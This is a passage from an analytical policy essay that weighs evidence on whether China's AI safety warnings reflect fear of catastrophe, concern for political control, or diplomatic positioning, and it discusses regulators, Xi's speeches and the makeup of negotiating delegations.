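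Budgets would be the most revealing test, but they are the hardest to check. The association had no visible budget in mid-2025, but its members have their own funds, and a laboratory's total budget doesn't show how much goes to safety. Cities such as Shanghai also pay for some of the work. Claims that China spends heavily on preventing a catastrophe, or almost nothing, are therefore probably guesses.

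Rules are easier to observe than motives, and they point more to concern for political control than to fear of catastrophe. A public chatbot must pass a political test before launch, but no equivalent rule requires a laboratory to show that people can shut down its model. In 2024 Sheehan said that stronger or new institutions for frontier safety, and regulations requiring developers to test for certain risks, would show greater seriousness. China has created institutions, but by early December a mandatory standard on agent safety was still being drafted.

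The control reading explains regulators' behaviour less well. If they cared only about politics, the CAC would have had little reason to warn about agents that escape control. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that the CAC had also flagged risks from AI in biology. CAICT ranked loss of control as a fairly low priority in 2025 but began testing for it within three months. A runaway AI would also threaten the Party's power, but if every danger to the country counts as a danger to the Party, no evidence could contradict the control reading.

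Xi's January speech is the best evidence that the warnings are not purely a message to foreigners. State media left his warning about control out of their summary of the speech. If he had mainly wanted foreigners to hear it, he could have said it at a conference, as he later did in Shanghai. However, Qiushi may have edited the text before publishing it in June, and outsiders can't compare it with a recording.

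The prediction that follows from MIRI's memo has not been properly tested. Trump has rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, so China can praise global rules without much risk that Washington will accept them. A real offer of mutual inspections would test whether Chinese officials mean what they say. Until someone makes one, their willingness to talk does not show that they would agree to inspections.

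Sheehan's 2024 reading fits the record best, though its predictions were also the easiest to meet. He expected both concern and competition, so more safety work and faster development would each seem to support him. His reading would be wrong if China dropped its safety work once it felt secure in the race, or if it stopped a leading model and accepted a long delay, but it appears to have done neither.

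*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) offers another explanation for the timing. It describes a cycle in which policy shifts between control and growth depending on how capable and economically strong China believes it is. On this view, the warnings of 2026 came partly from confidence. A government whose companies are catching up can more easily accept the drawbacks of new rules, and it has powerful domestic models to worry about. This view would also predict looser rules if the economy weakened or American models pulled far ahead, even if the danger stayed the same.

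### Motives inside the state

Chinese scientists and officials can have different motives and still all quote Xi on keeping AI under human control. Scientists who warn about extinction and Foreign Ministry officials who want a place in global rule-making could both support the association. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, puts political security first. The Commerce Ministry wants to protect Chinese technology and win relief from American controls.

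The shared phrase helps them work together, but foreigners may misjudge whom they are dealing with. An American who meets Andrew Yao may conclude that Beijing fears human extinction, while one who meets only trade officials may conclude that the whole subject is a bargaining tactic. Each would be right about the people they met, but those people might have little say over what a Chinese laboratory must do.

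For the same reason, the membership of China's next delegation could be more informative than its opening statement. China sent diplomats to Geneva. If it next sends engineers who test models, along with a CAC official who can turn their findings into a rule, the talks could affect how Chinese companies release their models. If He Lifeng brings only his trade team, China will probably talk mostly about chips.
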